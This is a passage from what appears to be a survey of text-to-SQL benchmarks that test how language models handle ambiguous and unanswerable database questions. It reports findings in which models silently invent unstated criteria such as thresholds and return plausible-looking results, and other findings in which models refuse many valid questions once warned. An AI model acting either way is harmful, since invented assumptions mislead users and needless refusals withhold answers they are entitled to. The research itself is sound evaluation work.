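| The three types of response | 62.4% | 74.8% |
| Also the definitions of all the question types | 74.1% | 83.5% |
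| Also the correct type for this question | 93.9% | 94.1% |

When models wrote SQL for these questions, 64% of their queries contained a number that appeared in neither the question nor the notes. For example, one model required a reputation of at least 1,000 for the gold badge. Of all the SQL answers to such questions, 78% returned rows, so the user would see a plausible list with no sign that the model had made up the rule.

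Missing links were the hardest type. Even when the prompt contained the correct label, models wrote SQL in 17% of these conversations on the BIRD databases and 11% on the Spider ones. Most of the queries connected the two tables in another way. For example, if a database records the departments of students and teachers, a query can match them by department, but a match doesn't show that the teacher taught the student.

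Models sometimes write SQL even for questions they have recognised as unanswerable. Without a label in the prompt, they did so for 10.5% of the unanswerable questions that they had correctly classified in a separate step. This fell to 2.0% when the prompt included their own classification. Asking a model to classify a question before it responds is therefore a simple way to reduce these failures, at least for questions it classifies correctly.

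Models more often made the mistake of writing SQL for an unanswerable question after trying to clarify it. The simulated user refuses to answer in such cases, and models then wrote SQL in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% when they had to respond to the same questions immediately. The refusal seems to have led them to guess, although it was further evidence that the information was unavailable.

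### How a warning changes the response

PremiseSQL measures how much a model's caution depends on its instructions. Lin and colleagues tested 16 models with three prompts. The plain prompt requests SQL but allows an empty answer. The mild warning adds that the question may contain errors and tells the model to check. The strong warning states that the question *is* flawed, which is true of the 1,800 altered questions but false of the 1,800 originals.

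Two models judged whether each response noticed a flaw, described the right kind of flaw and withheld the SQL, with half credit for partly withholding it. For the original questions, the table shows how often the model wrote SQL and how often it called the question valid. It also shows how often the SQL returned the correct result, based on the 1,726 originals that the team could check reliably.

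| Measure | Plain prompt | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a flaw | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Described the right kind of flaw | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Held back SQL for a flawed question | 17.7% | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Wrote SQL for an original | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Called an original valid | not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |
| Correct SQL for an original | 71.3% | 65.2% | 39.9% |

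The mild warning is the most realistic of the three, since a developer could put it in front of every question. It more than tripled the score for holding back SQL and lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points. The strong warning mainly tests whether a model will contradict its prompt. Most of the extra caution it produces is indiscriminate, because models also refuse many valid questions.

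These averages cover all nine kinds of flaw, including ambiguity. With the mild warning, models detected 97% of internal contradictions, 92% of conflicts between question and schema, 90% of requests that SQL can't handle and 86% of questions that needed outside facts. They detected only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those with an unclear purpose. As in ABISS, models are much better at detecting that something is missing than that a phrase has two meanings.

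The questions with a reduced schema are an exception, at 59%. A gap may be harder to notice when the wording is natural and related columns remain. But these questions also skipped the review, so some may still have an answer.

The models also differ greatly in how they react to each prompt:

| Model | Flaws noticed, plain | Flaws noticed, mild | SQL for originals, mild | SQL for originals, strong |
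|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek V3.2 detected the most flaws after a mild warning, but it also declined more than half of the valid questions. One was about the most common first name in a table that stores full names. The model declined it because the table had no first-name column, although SQL can extract the first word of a name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected fewer flaws but answered nearly all the valid questions, which would make it far more useful to most people.

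Under the plain prompt, which gives no warning, newer models detected more of the flaws. GPT-5.4 detected 26% and GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%, while Claude Opus improved from 28% in version 4.6 to 49% in version 5.5. Every model still missed more than half.

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that the most common cause was an unsupported assumption, which both judges identified in 73% of the failures. A model might count all of a patient's allergies when the question is about the serious ones, or search the descriptions for the word "severe". Some models flagged the problem but wrote the query anyway. GPT-5.4 wrote that the table had no severity column, then counted every allergy as the "closest interpretation". PremiseSQL gives such a response no credit for withholding SQL, though a user who read the note would at least know what the number meant.

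The even split between flawed and valid questions also makes the warnings look more effective than they would if flawed questions were rarer. After a mild warning, 80% of the models' objections were justified, but that figure would fall to about 31% if only one question in ten were flawed and the error rates stayed the same.

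## What changes when the model may ask the user a question?

A model that cannot tell whether "capacity" means standing room or seats can ask the user. Researchers test this in two ways. Some write the whole conversation in advance, including the clarifying question and the reply, and the model only produces the final query. Others let the model decide whether to ask and what to ask, and a simulated user replies. The simulated user is usually another language model that has information about the intended reading that the tested model cannot see.

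### Conversations written in advance

PRACTIQ's conversations are scripted, so by the time a model has to write SQL for the stadium question, the script's assistant has already offered standing and seating capacity, and the user has chosen one. In 2024, Dong and colleagues tested DIN-SQL on these scripts with several models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, execution accuracy averaged 71.3% on conversations about ambiguous and unanswerable questions, compared with 79.2% on ordinary Spider questions. With Mistral Large 2, the figures were 72.0% and 78.7%.

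These scores measure how well a model uses a clarification. They don't measure whether it would have asked for one, because every model receives the same script regardless of whether it would ask. The assistant's question in the script also names the two competing columns, so the model doesn't have to find the ambiguity, which is the hardest part. When AmbiSQL had to find the ambiguity itself, it often asked about the wrong thing.

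CLARITY's conversations are also scripted, but Sarwar and colleagues vary how helpful the user is. In the examples below, the assistant has asked whether "name" means the customer's name or the product's. The percentages are averages for the five models they tested.

| User's reply | Example | Accuracy on Spider | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | "Product Name" | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| Verbose | "I mean product names grouped by cities" | 81.0% | 48.4% |
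| Partial | "prod name" | 77.1% | 44.4% |
| Unhelpful | "i don't know" | 70.6% | 61.8% |

Sarwar and colleagues conclude that verbose replies help because they give more context. That fits the Spider results, but on BIRD the models did best when the user gave them no information.

The rows probably don't measure the same thing. After an unhelpful reply, the script ends with the assistant declining to answer, so a model gets credit for returning "null" instead of a query. The concise row seems to include unanswerable questions. LLaMA-3.3 handled Spider's ambiguous questions about as well as the other models, but it scored only 42.3% in the concise group and was by far the worst on questions about missing columns. On Spider, all five models rank in the same order in the concise group as on missing-column questions.

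Verbose and partial replies are easier to compare, and scores are about four points lower with partial replies on both datasets. The drop may be small because partial replies still contain most of what the model needs. In the insurance example, the assistant asks which date and which amount the user means, and the user answers "made and settled", so the model only has to match the two words to the two questions in order.

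### How a simulated user replies

In ABISS, a model may ask up to three questions before it has to write a query or explain why none is possible. The council of three models that built the dataset also plays the user. It first votes on what kind of clarifying question the model has asked, and the result determines what the reply can contain. For "List recent courses", the three kinds could look like this:

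| Label | Clarifying question | Basis of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | What period does "recent" cover? | Hidden knowledge about the intended reading |
| Technical | Should the courses be in date order? | Fragments of the gold query |
| Irrelevant | What is the correct SQL? | None: the user refuses in a fixed sentence |

A tied vote counts as irrelevant. One council member writes the reply in the style of the original question, and the same member answers every tested model at that point. If the hidden information doesn't answer the model's question, the user states no preference. Sullutrone and colleagues manually audited 220 turns and found that 94.6% of the labels were right, after weighting the sample to represent all turns. No reply leaked SQL or schema details, which would have spoiled the test by giving the model information it should find itself, such as the right column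 name.

Two control runs show how much the conversation affects accuracy. In one, the model has to respond without asking a question. In the other, the conversation starts with a completed clarification that states what the user means. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models on ambiguous questions in these two runs and in the run where the model may ask. In all three, the prompt gave the correct subtype of the question.

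| Databases | No asking allowed | Asking allowed | Meaning given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 20.3% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Spider | 24.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% |

Letting the model ask the user a question recovered 85% of the gap between the two controls on the BIRD databases (44.3 of 52.1 points) and 90% on the Spider databases. Some of the errors that remain even when the model is given the meaning in advance probably come from mistakes in the benchmark's gold queries, since human auditors rejected about a sixth of the gold queries they checked across the two datasets.

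When the model cannot ask, scores are lower than guessing alone would explain. Each question has two simulated users with different readings, so a model that always picked one reading and wrote SQL as well as it did when given the intended meaning would score about 36% on BIRD. The actual score of 20.3% may be lower because a model that cannot ask about an ambiguity sometimes declines to write a query.

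Models had little trouble understanding the replies. After a reply to a relevant question, their accuracy was only 1.8 to 2.8 points lower than when they were given the meaning in advance for the same conversations. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations in which the model never asked a question. Differences in how often models asked also changed their ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash scored below GPT-OSS and Nemotron when all three knew the meaning, but above both in dialogue, where it asked in 96% of conversations.

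The first question usually determined the outcome. Models later asked a relevant question in only 7% of cases where the first was technical and 17% where it was irrelevant. When they wrote a query directly after a reply to one of these misdirected questions, a quarter of the time they chose the interpretation the user didn't want.

### Why a wrong label stops a model from asking

Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 64.6% to 53.7% on BIRD and from 78.9% to 68.0% on Spider when the models relied on their own classification of the subtype, as a real system must, rather than being given the correct one.

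Nearly all of the loss was on questions the model had misclassified. In the recognition test, models called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. When the prompt contained their own wrong label for those questions, they asked for clarification in 15% of conversations. Replacing it with the correct label raised this to 80%. The models rarely overruled the label, even though the prompt described it as strong evidence that could be mistaken.

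The best classifiers were the least likely to ask about ambiguous questions they had called answerable. Qwen3.8-Flash asked in 0.8% of these conversations and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 3.0%. With the correct label, they asked in 89.5% and 59.6%. Across the ten models, better classifiers tended to ask less often about the ambiguous questions they had missed (rank correlation −0.67). This may be because the questions a good classifier gets wrong have a very strong default reading, so the model misses the ambiguity the second time too.

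Having models classify each question before responding made them better at declining unanswerable questions but did little for ambiguous ones. On the Spider databases, accuracy on ambiguous questions was 68.0% with the model's own label and 67.0% with neither a label nor a list of categories.

### Several ambiguities and a limited budget

ABISS gives each question one main problem, while *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts an average of 3.9 ambiguities into each of 600 tasks. Twelve annotators took clear tasks from LiveSQLBench and made them vaguer by introducing phrases such as "elderly people", leaving out details such as the number of decimal places, and removing definitions from the supplied notes. In one example, "urgent care" depends on a measure called AVS, which depends on two other measures. Without the definition of AVS, the model cannot connect the phrase to the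 data unless it asks.

Each ambiguity has one recorded clarification, linked to a fragment of the gold query. Every task also has a follow-up request, which the model receives only if it completes the first part. About a third of the tasks involve managing data as well as reading it, so the follow-up can depend on what the first query did.

The benchmark has two settings. In the conversational one, a model can ask as many questions as there are recorded ambiguities, plus three, and then submits a query with one chance to correct it. In the agentic one, the model chooses freely among nine actions, including reading the notes, testing queries and asking the user. Each action has a price, and for a task with m ambiguities the default budget is

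B = 6 + 2m + 2 × 3

With four ambiguities, that is seven clarifying questions in the conversational setting and 20 units in the agentic one. These are the success rates of four of the seven models tested in 2025:

| Model | Conversational, first part | Conversational, both parts | Agentic, first part | Agentic, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
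| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |

The 2026 conference version of *BIRD-INTERACT* reports the same headline scores for GPT-5, which came last of the seven models in the conversational setting and first in the agentic one. To investigate the poor conversational result, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifications that o3-mini and Qwen-3-Coder had obtained, then had it write the SQL. Its success rate rose considerably, so the questions it had asked were part of the problem. Its lead in the agentic setting is harder to interpret, because models in that setting can also learn from failed queries.

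Poor questioning is not the main reason for the low scores. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gave a model a clarification for every annotated ambiguity and kept only the tasks whose first part the model could then solve. That left 225 of the 600 tasks, or 37.5%, and 171 of the 300 in a version with simpler databases. On most of the full set, this model would have failed even after asking every question the annotators had anticipated. The remaining difficulty could lie in the SQL or in choices the annotators didn't record.

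Asking more questions can still help. Huo and colleagues varied the simulated user's patience and compared the results with those from a version of each task that states everything at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model that did better in conversation than with the complete task, according to the project's website (BIRD-INTERACT, 2025). In ABISS, by contrast, average accuracy was always higher when models were given the intended meaning in advance.

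### Telling a wrong reading from wrong SQL

A single success rate cannot show whether a model misunderstood the user or wrote a bad query. *ARCS* measures the two separately. It is also the hardest of these benchmarks to build. GPT-4.1 proposed 180 questions for each of six unmodified databases, five from BIRD and one from Spider 2.0. *ARCS* kept 101 of these, revised some, and recorded every ambiguity, every reading and the SQL for every combination of readings. This took about two and a half hours per question. In a second pass, it found mistakes in more than 60% of its own first annotations, including missing readings. After a third pass, the figure was below 2%.

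In one example, the user asks for the total revenue for each nation in 1995, which has 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings. Revenue can be before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's. The date has four options, including the order date and the date of receipt. A list of 32 complete questions would be tedious to read, so the paper proposes "structured disambiguation", in which the user answers four multiple-choice questions with ten options in all. For vague words such as "high", the user sets a threshold with a slider.

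The benchmark draws several intended readings for each question, which produces 311 tasks. (One passage of the paper says 331, but the published percentages fit 311.) A model takes three tests:

1. It lists every ambiguity and reading. "Full recall" is the share of tasks in which nothing is missing, and "perfect" is the share in which the list also contains nothing extra.
2. It writes SQL after receiving the correct reading.
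3. It does the whole task with a simulated user.

The difference between the second and third scores is the accuracy lost because the model had to work out the reading itself.

| Model | Full recall | Correct SQL, reading given | Correct SQL, whole task | Lost to disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 67.5% | 57.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 74.6% | 51.8% | 22.8 points |
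| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 65.3% | 44.1% | 21.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 67.9% | 38.6% | 29.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7% | 52.1% | 26.1% | 26.0 points |

GPT-6 Sol writes better SQL than GPT-5 but does worse on the whole task, because it misses more readings. A researcher who saw only the final score might have concluded that the newer model was worse at SQL.

The figures in *ARCS* suggest that models fail more often because of SQL errors than because of disambiguation, although the paper calls disambiguation the main bottleneck because full recall is much lower than SQL accuracy. GPT-6 Sol failed 25.4% of tasks even when given the correct reading, and its failure rate rose by another 22.8 points when it had to find the reading itself. By this calculation, every tested model lost more to SQL than to disambiguation, though the two losses were close for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus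 4.5. Full recall is low partly because it requires a model to list every reading, which is more than the user needs. GPT-6 Sol completed 51.8% of the tasks but listed every reading in only 40.8%. A model can succeed with an incomplete list if the missing reading isn't the one the user wants. The scoring also allows extra columns, so a table with both gross and net revenue counts as correct even if the model never asks the user which one they meant.

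Despite its high recall, GPT-5 had a "perfect" score of 0%, meaning that in every task it missed something or added at least one unrecorded ambiguity or reading. GPT-6 Sol scored 9.3%. Some of the extra readings were plainly wrong, as when one model treated "year" as open-ended although the database had tables only for 2022 and 2023. The simulated user can reject a pointless question without lowering the model's accuracy, but an impatient person might prefer GPT-6 Sol.

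*ARCS* therefore also estimates the user's effort, as a tenth of the tokens (word-like units) that the simulated user reads plus all those it writes. The paper compares methods using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Method | Correct on the whole task | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, one question allowed | 31.5% | 20 |
| Conversation, three questions allowed | 39.6% | 27 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
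| List of complete interpretations | 28.9% | 39 |
| Multiple choice and sliders | 42.4% | 18 |

Multiple choice was about as accurate as an unlimited conversation and took roughly half the effort. Eight people who regularly analyse data also tried both methods. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effort at 2.63 with multiple choice and 3.50 in conversation. Their confidence in the results was almost the same, at 5.38 and 5.25. The paper doesn't report whether their answers were more accurate.

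### Are simulated users too helpful?

A real user may misread the question, pick the wrong option, lose interest or have a new idea halfway through. Most simulated users do none of this. Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never gives vague or mistaken clarifications or changes its mind.

Early user simulators disclosed too much, because a language model that knows the gold query tends to reveal it. Huo and colleagues collected 2,100 clarifying questions with the correct type of response for each. Ordinary simulators failed to refuse improper questions, such as requests for the answer, up to 67.4% of the time. The team's own simulator first decides whether a question concerns a recorded ambiguity, another reasonable detail of the query, or something it should refuse, and only then writes a reply. This reduced failures to as little as 2.7%.

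*ARCS* adopted the two-stage design after its first simulator revealed answers to questions nobody had asked. Its simulated user answers only one question at a time. *ARCS* criticizes BIRD-Interact for restricting how a system can interact with the user, which is fair for the conversational setting but less so for the agentic one.

Limits on patience make the users less obliging, and BIRD-Interact's follow-up tasks make them more demanding. But each follow-up is a new request, and the user never takes back an earlier one. CLARITY includes unhelpful users, but their replies are scripted, so a model cannot try a better question. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) focuses on miscommunication and changing intentions, and tests seven published clarification methods through the same interface.

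Huo and colleagues also compared their simulator with people. Human experts took the user's part in 100 tasks with each of the seven models, and the models' success rates had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the simulator. The correlation was 0.61 for an ordinary simulator also based on GPT-4o. With only seven models, a standard 95% interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.24 to 0.98, so the improvement could be chance. A high correlation also shows only that roughly the same models do well with people and with the simulator, not that the simulator behaves like a person.

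*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a more direct check of simulated chatbot users. It has a simulator attempt the tasks from real conversations, then compares the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight features, including length, feedback, knowledge and errors. A similar comparison for database users would need records of people clarifying their own questions.

Some conclusions would survive less reliable users. Suppose a model writes correct SQL with probability a once it has the right reading, and a user's reply leads it to the right reading with probability r. If a share d of users want the model's default reading, then

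accuracy with asking = r × a

accuracy without asking = d × a

Asking improves accuracy whenever r, the share of replies that lead to the right reading, is greater than d, the share of users who want the default reading. ABISS gives each reading to one of its two simulated users, so d is about 0.5, and asking would improve accuracy even if four replies in ten were misleading. But if 90% of real users want the default, asking improves accuracy only if more than 90% of replies lead to the right reading, and it takes up every user's time. The large gain from asking in ABISS therefore depends on assuming both that users reply reliably and that they want each reading equally often.

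Simulated users are also less useful than real ones because they can choose only from the readings that the benchmark recorded. If a model asks whether "capacity" means seats or standing room, a real user who wants the total can answer "both together". If the benchmark didn't record the total as a reading, a simulated user can't ask for it, and a model gets no credit for offering it.

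## Do generated questions resemble the ones people ask, and do the scores carry over?

The Stack Exchange Data Explorer is a public website where anyone can write SQL queries about a network of question-and-answer sites and save them with a title and description. In *Text-to-SQL in the Wild*, Hazoom, Malik and Bogin (2021) used its logs to build SEDE, a dataset of 12,023 pairs of text and query. They examined 100 pairs from each of three datasets and found an underspecified text or a hidden assumption in 87 from SEDE, 14 from Spider and 15 from ATIS, the flight dataset.

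Hazoom and colleagues counted a pair if any part of the query was missing from the text or unclear in it, so the 87% includes real questions that aren't ambiguous in the sense used so far. "Top users" is ambiguous in that sense, because it could mean the users with the highest reputation or those with the most answers. But "last 500 posts" also counts, because it doesn't specify which columns to show. So does a pair whose query leaves out the site's special "Community" account when the text doesn't mention it, though a careful analyst might leave it out anyway.

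The people in SEDE also wrote their own SQL, so their titles are labels for finished queries, not requests to someone else. Hazoom and colleagues acknowledge that ideal data would come from people who know neither SQL nor the schema and need someone else to answer. Such people might give more detail than a title does but would be less likely to use words that match the columns, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

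Some mismatches are mistakes, because users often changed a query and forgot to update the title. For example, one title about users in Brazil belonged to a query about Russia. The team checked 2,000 pairs by hand, kept 1,024, corrected 690 and dropped the rest.

In 40 of the 100 sampled pairs, the query had a blank for the next user to fill in. One person wanted posts with "significantly more" bad answers than good ones and left the ratio blank. The blank works much like the sliders in *ARCS*.

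There is little other evidence from real use. Wang and colleagues' figure of about 20% for ambiguous or unanswerable questions is based only on questions that a commercial product had failed to handle. Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, collected 1,500 questions that people had put to Beijing's city data service online, by telephone or in person. About 88% named no database or table. That is similar to the SEDE figure but measures something else, since a question can be clear without naming a table.

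*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) argues that people who are cooperating normally leave out some details and rely on the other party to fill them in. Someone who asks for the last 500 posts probably expects the system to choose sensible columns. A high rate of underspecified questions therefore doesn't imply that a system should ask for clarification equally often.

### Ambiguity that nobody planned

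Spider's creators tried to exclude ambiguous questions but did not fully succeed. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* reports a manual review of Spider test questions on which language models disagreed with the gold query. The review found 43 gold queries that are probably wrong, about 2% of the test set, and 42 questions with other problems.

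More than half of those 42 questions leave unclear which columns to return. Others have two clearly different meanings. One asks for "the locations that have works painted before 1885 and after 1930". The gold query returns only locations with works from both periods, but the user might want locations with works from either. Another 335 questions, about 15% of the test set, have a gold query that sorts the rows and limits how many it returns, and most don't specify how to handle ties.

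This search probably missed some ambiguous questions. Models tend to default to the same reading of a question, so if they all generated the same query as the annotator, the search would not have revealed the other reading.

In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) examined all 106 of BIRD's development questions about one financial database and 20 questions about each of four others. They judged 17 of the financial questions (16%) and 4 of the other 80 (5%) to be vague or ambiguous. Six of the 186 questions did not match anything in their database, so a few questions in this standard dataset may be unanswerable.

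*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* found ambiguity or an unclear output format in about 15% of the questions it examined in each of two datasets. One BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap. The race has taken place many times, and the user could mean one year or all of them. The question also doesn't specify whether to return the driver's name or identification number. The gold query also mistakenly sorts the lap times as text.

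| Questions | What counted as unclear | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SEDE | Any part of the query is missing from the text or unclear in it | 87 of 100 |
| Spider | Same | 14 of 100 |
| KaggleDBQA | At least one of two people marked the question ambiguous | 112 of 272 (41%) |
| BIRD, five databases | Vague or ambiguous wording | 21 of 186 (11%) |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Several reasonable readings or an unclear output format | 78 of 498 (16%) |
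| Spider 2.0-Snow | Same | 18 of 121 (15%) |

A looser standard gives much higher numbers. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, a company's analysis of Spider 2.0-Snow, counts an average of 10 to 12 points of ambiguity per question, while CLARITY's questions have at most two ambiguous terms. One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first transaction, for visitors who bought something in February 2017. The analysis finds 11 ambiguities in it, including the time zone and what counts as a visit. If each had only two options and the choices were independent, the question would have 2¹¹ = 2,048 readings. A user would not want to answer 11 clarifying questions, so a system has to judge which ambiguities matter.

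Errors in human-written datasets also make them an unreliable standard for judging synthetic ones. When Wretblad and colleagues corrected only the gold queries for the financial database, a simple prompt to GPT-3.5 overtook two more elaborate methods, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, and MAC-SQL fell from first place to joint last. The 2026 audit corrected both questions and queries in 100 examples sampled from BIRD, and MAC-SQL rose from 14th place to 5th. The rankings of 16 systems before and after that correction correlated at only 0.32.

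### How generated questions differ from real ones

Generated questions are usually fluent. *RingSQL* (2026) gives fluency scores of 89 to 91 to most of the model-written datasets it compared, higher than the human-written questions in Spider and BIRD. It attributes the difference to annotators caring more about covering many kinds of query than about natural phrasing. Hazoom and colleagues give an example of unnatural phrasing from Spider, "titles of films that include 'Deleted Scenes' in their special feature section", which most people would shorten to "films with deleted scenes".

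But fluent questions aren't necessarily realistic. Wretblad and colleagues found 23 spelling or grammar errors in the 106 financial questions, and people typing in a hurry probably make at least as many. The company expert who judged SQUAB's unanswerable questions also rated 54 ambiguous ones for naturalness, or how human they sounded, and gave 46 of them the top mark. This rating doesn't measure whether anyone at the company would ask them.

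*TACO* allows a more direct comparison, because it pairs the 1,500 real questions with 13,000 synthetic ones about public data from Beijing and the United States. To imitate the structure of real queries, the generator samples an outline, such as "select a column from a table, sort, and keep the first row", with frequencies estimated partly from the Beijing queries. It then fills in real tables and columns. A language model invents a plausible purpose and writes a question, which may include colloquial phrasing and unstated conditions.

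The two sets are similar on the available statistics. They have similar question and query lengths, and 78% to 87% of the synthetic questions name no database or table. Reviewers judged 80.5% of 240 synthetic pairs correct and rated their realism at about 4 out of 5.

The published examples look less alike. In the real one, a resident complains that a car repair shop is polluting and seems to have no licence, and wants someone to check the area's emissions data. The synthetic one begins "Join student performance data with community health statistics" and asks about the relationship between health and school results across districts. Few people without a technical background would use "join" this way. The gold query also matches school districts in Washington state with community areas in Chicago, which makes no sense. Copying the structure of real queries doesn't ensure that anyone would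 have a reason to ask the resulting question.

*TACO* also cannot be used to check whether synthetic ambiguity resembles real ambiguity, because it gives each question one gold answer, even if the question could mean several things. The team selected real questions for which experts had written a correct query, so the dataset has no unanswerable ones. The repair shop example shows how much the experts had to decide. The resident asked about compliance, but the experts' query returns pollution readings for businesses with "Industrial Zone" in the address and does not compare them with any emission standard.

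### Do scores on synthetic questions predict scores on real ones?

Privacy rules prevented Deng and colleagues from sending the real questions to closed models, so only three open models have scores on both sets. The table shows execution accuracy for each model alone and with a system that rewrites the question, searches for relevant tables and plans the query.

| Model | Real, alone | Real, with system | Synthetic Beijing, alone | Synthetic Beijing, with system | Synthetic US, alone | Synthetic US, with system |
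|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-33B | 8.5% | 28.2% | 9.0% | 28.8% | 10.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.9% | 19.8% | 6.5% | 20.3% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | 5.3% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 22.7% | 8.2% | 19.7% |

Scores on the synthetic questions are close to those on the real ones, though usually slightly higher. CodeS ranks first throughout. Qwen and Llama swap places between the two sets when the models work alone, but they are only 0.6 percentage points apart on the real questions, or about nine questions, so the swap could be due to chance.

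Results on the synthetic questions also predict the system's overall benefit well. The system improved CodeS by 19.7 points on the real questions, 19.8 on the synthetic Beijing ones and 17.7 on the synthetic US ones. The effects of its last step, planning, are less consistent. On both the real and the synthetic Beijing questions, planning slightly helped CodeS and Llama and hurt Qwen. On the US questions, it hurt CodeS and Llama and helped Qwen. These effects were at most about three points, so they are only weak evidence that synthetic questions are more informative when their data is similar to that of the real questions.

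Most of the system's benefit comes from its search for relevant tables, which added 13 to 16 points on the real questions. Rewriting questions to make them clearer, the step most relevant to ambiguity, added only 1.2 to 1.7 points. The close match in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether scores on a test of ambiguity would carry over equally well.

### Replacing questions written by people

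Papicchio and colleagues tested whether SQUAB's ambiguous questions could replace AMBROSIA's human-written ones. They generated new questions from AMBROSIA's tables and ran four models on both sets. Their score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They then compared the two rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (six for four models).

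| Type of ambiguity | Cost, human | Cost, SQUAB | Average F1, human | Average F1, SQUAB | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | $769 | $2.30 | 20.3% | 34.3% | 1.0 |
| Attachment | $153 | $0.67 | 23.8% | 32.5% | 0.92 |
| Column | $183 | $0.30 | 38.0% | 28.5% | 0.67 |

The paper gives total costs of $1,105 and, for SQUAB, $4.53, although its three SQUAB figures add up to only $3.27. Either way, the saving is more than 99%. The SQUAB figure covers only the language model calls, not the work of writing the pipeline, checking the questions or building AMBROSIA's databases.

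A tau of 0.67 means that one of the six pairs changed order, in this case GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.92 reflects a tie between the two Llama models on SQUAB's questions. (The paper prints an average of 0.75, but the mean of the three values is 0.86.)

Agreement on four models is weak evidence, however, because a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24 and have at most one pair in the wrong order one time in six. Questions that GPT-4o wrote without the SQUAB pipeline gave a tau of 0.66 for scope, 0.33 for attachment and 0.67 for column ambiguity. SQUAB agreed clearly better with the human-written questions on scope and attachment, but GPT-4o alone did just as well on column ambiguity.

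The absolute scores did not carry over. GPT-4o-mini scored 17% on human-written scope questions and 38% on SQUAB's. On average, the models scored lowest on scope and highest on column ambiguity when the questions were human-written, but the order was reversed on SQUAB's. This may be partly because AMBROSIA's scope questions require several tables, which SQUAB merges into one. A developer who used SQUAB to decide which kind of ambiguity to work on first could still choose the wrong one.

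Annotators wrote AMBROSIA's questions for databases designed to be ambiguous, so those questions are also not a sample of what users ask. The experiment therefore shows how well one benchmark can substitute for another, and both could differ from real use in the same way.

### What happened on a company's tables

Scores fell when Papicchio and colleagues generated questions from 33 tables in Beaver, the company database. The table shows the best model and its F1 score for each type of ambiguity.

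| Type of ambiguity | AMBROSIA's tables | Beaver's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Llama 3.1 70B, 43% | GPT-4o-mini, 16% |
| Attachment | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 59% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 17% |
| Column | Llama 3.1 70B, 36% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 21% |

The change in ranking is most convincing for column ambiguity, where Llama 3.1 70B fell from first place on AMBROSIA to third on Beaver, because that result is based on 253 Beaver questions. There were only 32 scope questions, so GPT-4o-mini's lead there amounts to about three questions. A company that chose Llama based on its AMBROSIA scores might have done better with another model.

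Papicchio and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to ambiguity. They compared Gemini's results on clear and ambiguous questions about Beaver, and for queries that simply select columns, its F1 fell from 95% to 6%. But missed readings alone are unlikely to explain a fall that large. A model that ignored the ambiguity and wrote one correct query would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1/k on a question with k readings, which gives

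F1 = 2 / (k + 1)

That is 67% for two readings, and it falls to 6% only with about 32. The Beaver tables have an average of 12 columns, so Gemini must often have matched none of the gold queries. One possible cause is that GPT-4o was prompted to leave an output column's name out of the question if readers could infer it. A model could then return slightly different columns and get no credit.

### Why the mix of questions matters

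Even if a model behaved identically on real and generated questions, its warnings could be much less useful in practice. Suppose a share r of questions are ambiguous, and a model flags a share h of those and a share f of the clear ones. The share of its warnings that are right is

rh / (rh + (1 − r)f)

The table uses h = 50%, which is close to how often models recognised ambiguous questions in ABISS, and two false-alarm rates.

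| Share of questions that are ambiguous | Warnings that are right, f = 10% | Warnings that are right, f = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 58% |
| 16%, as in the audit of BIRD Mini-Dev | 49% | 70% |
| 54%, as in the BIRD part of ABISS | 85% | 94% |
| 87%, as in SEDE's broad count | 97% | 99% |

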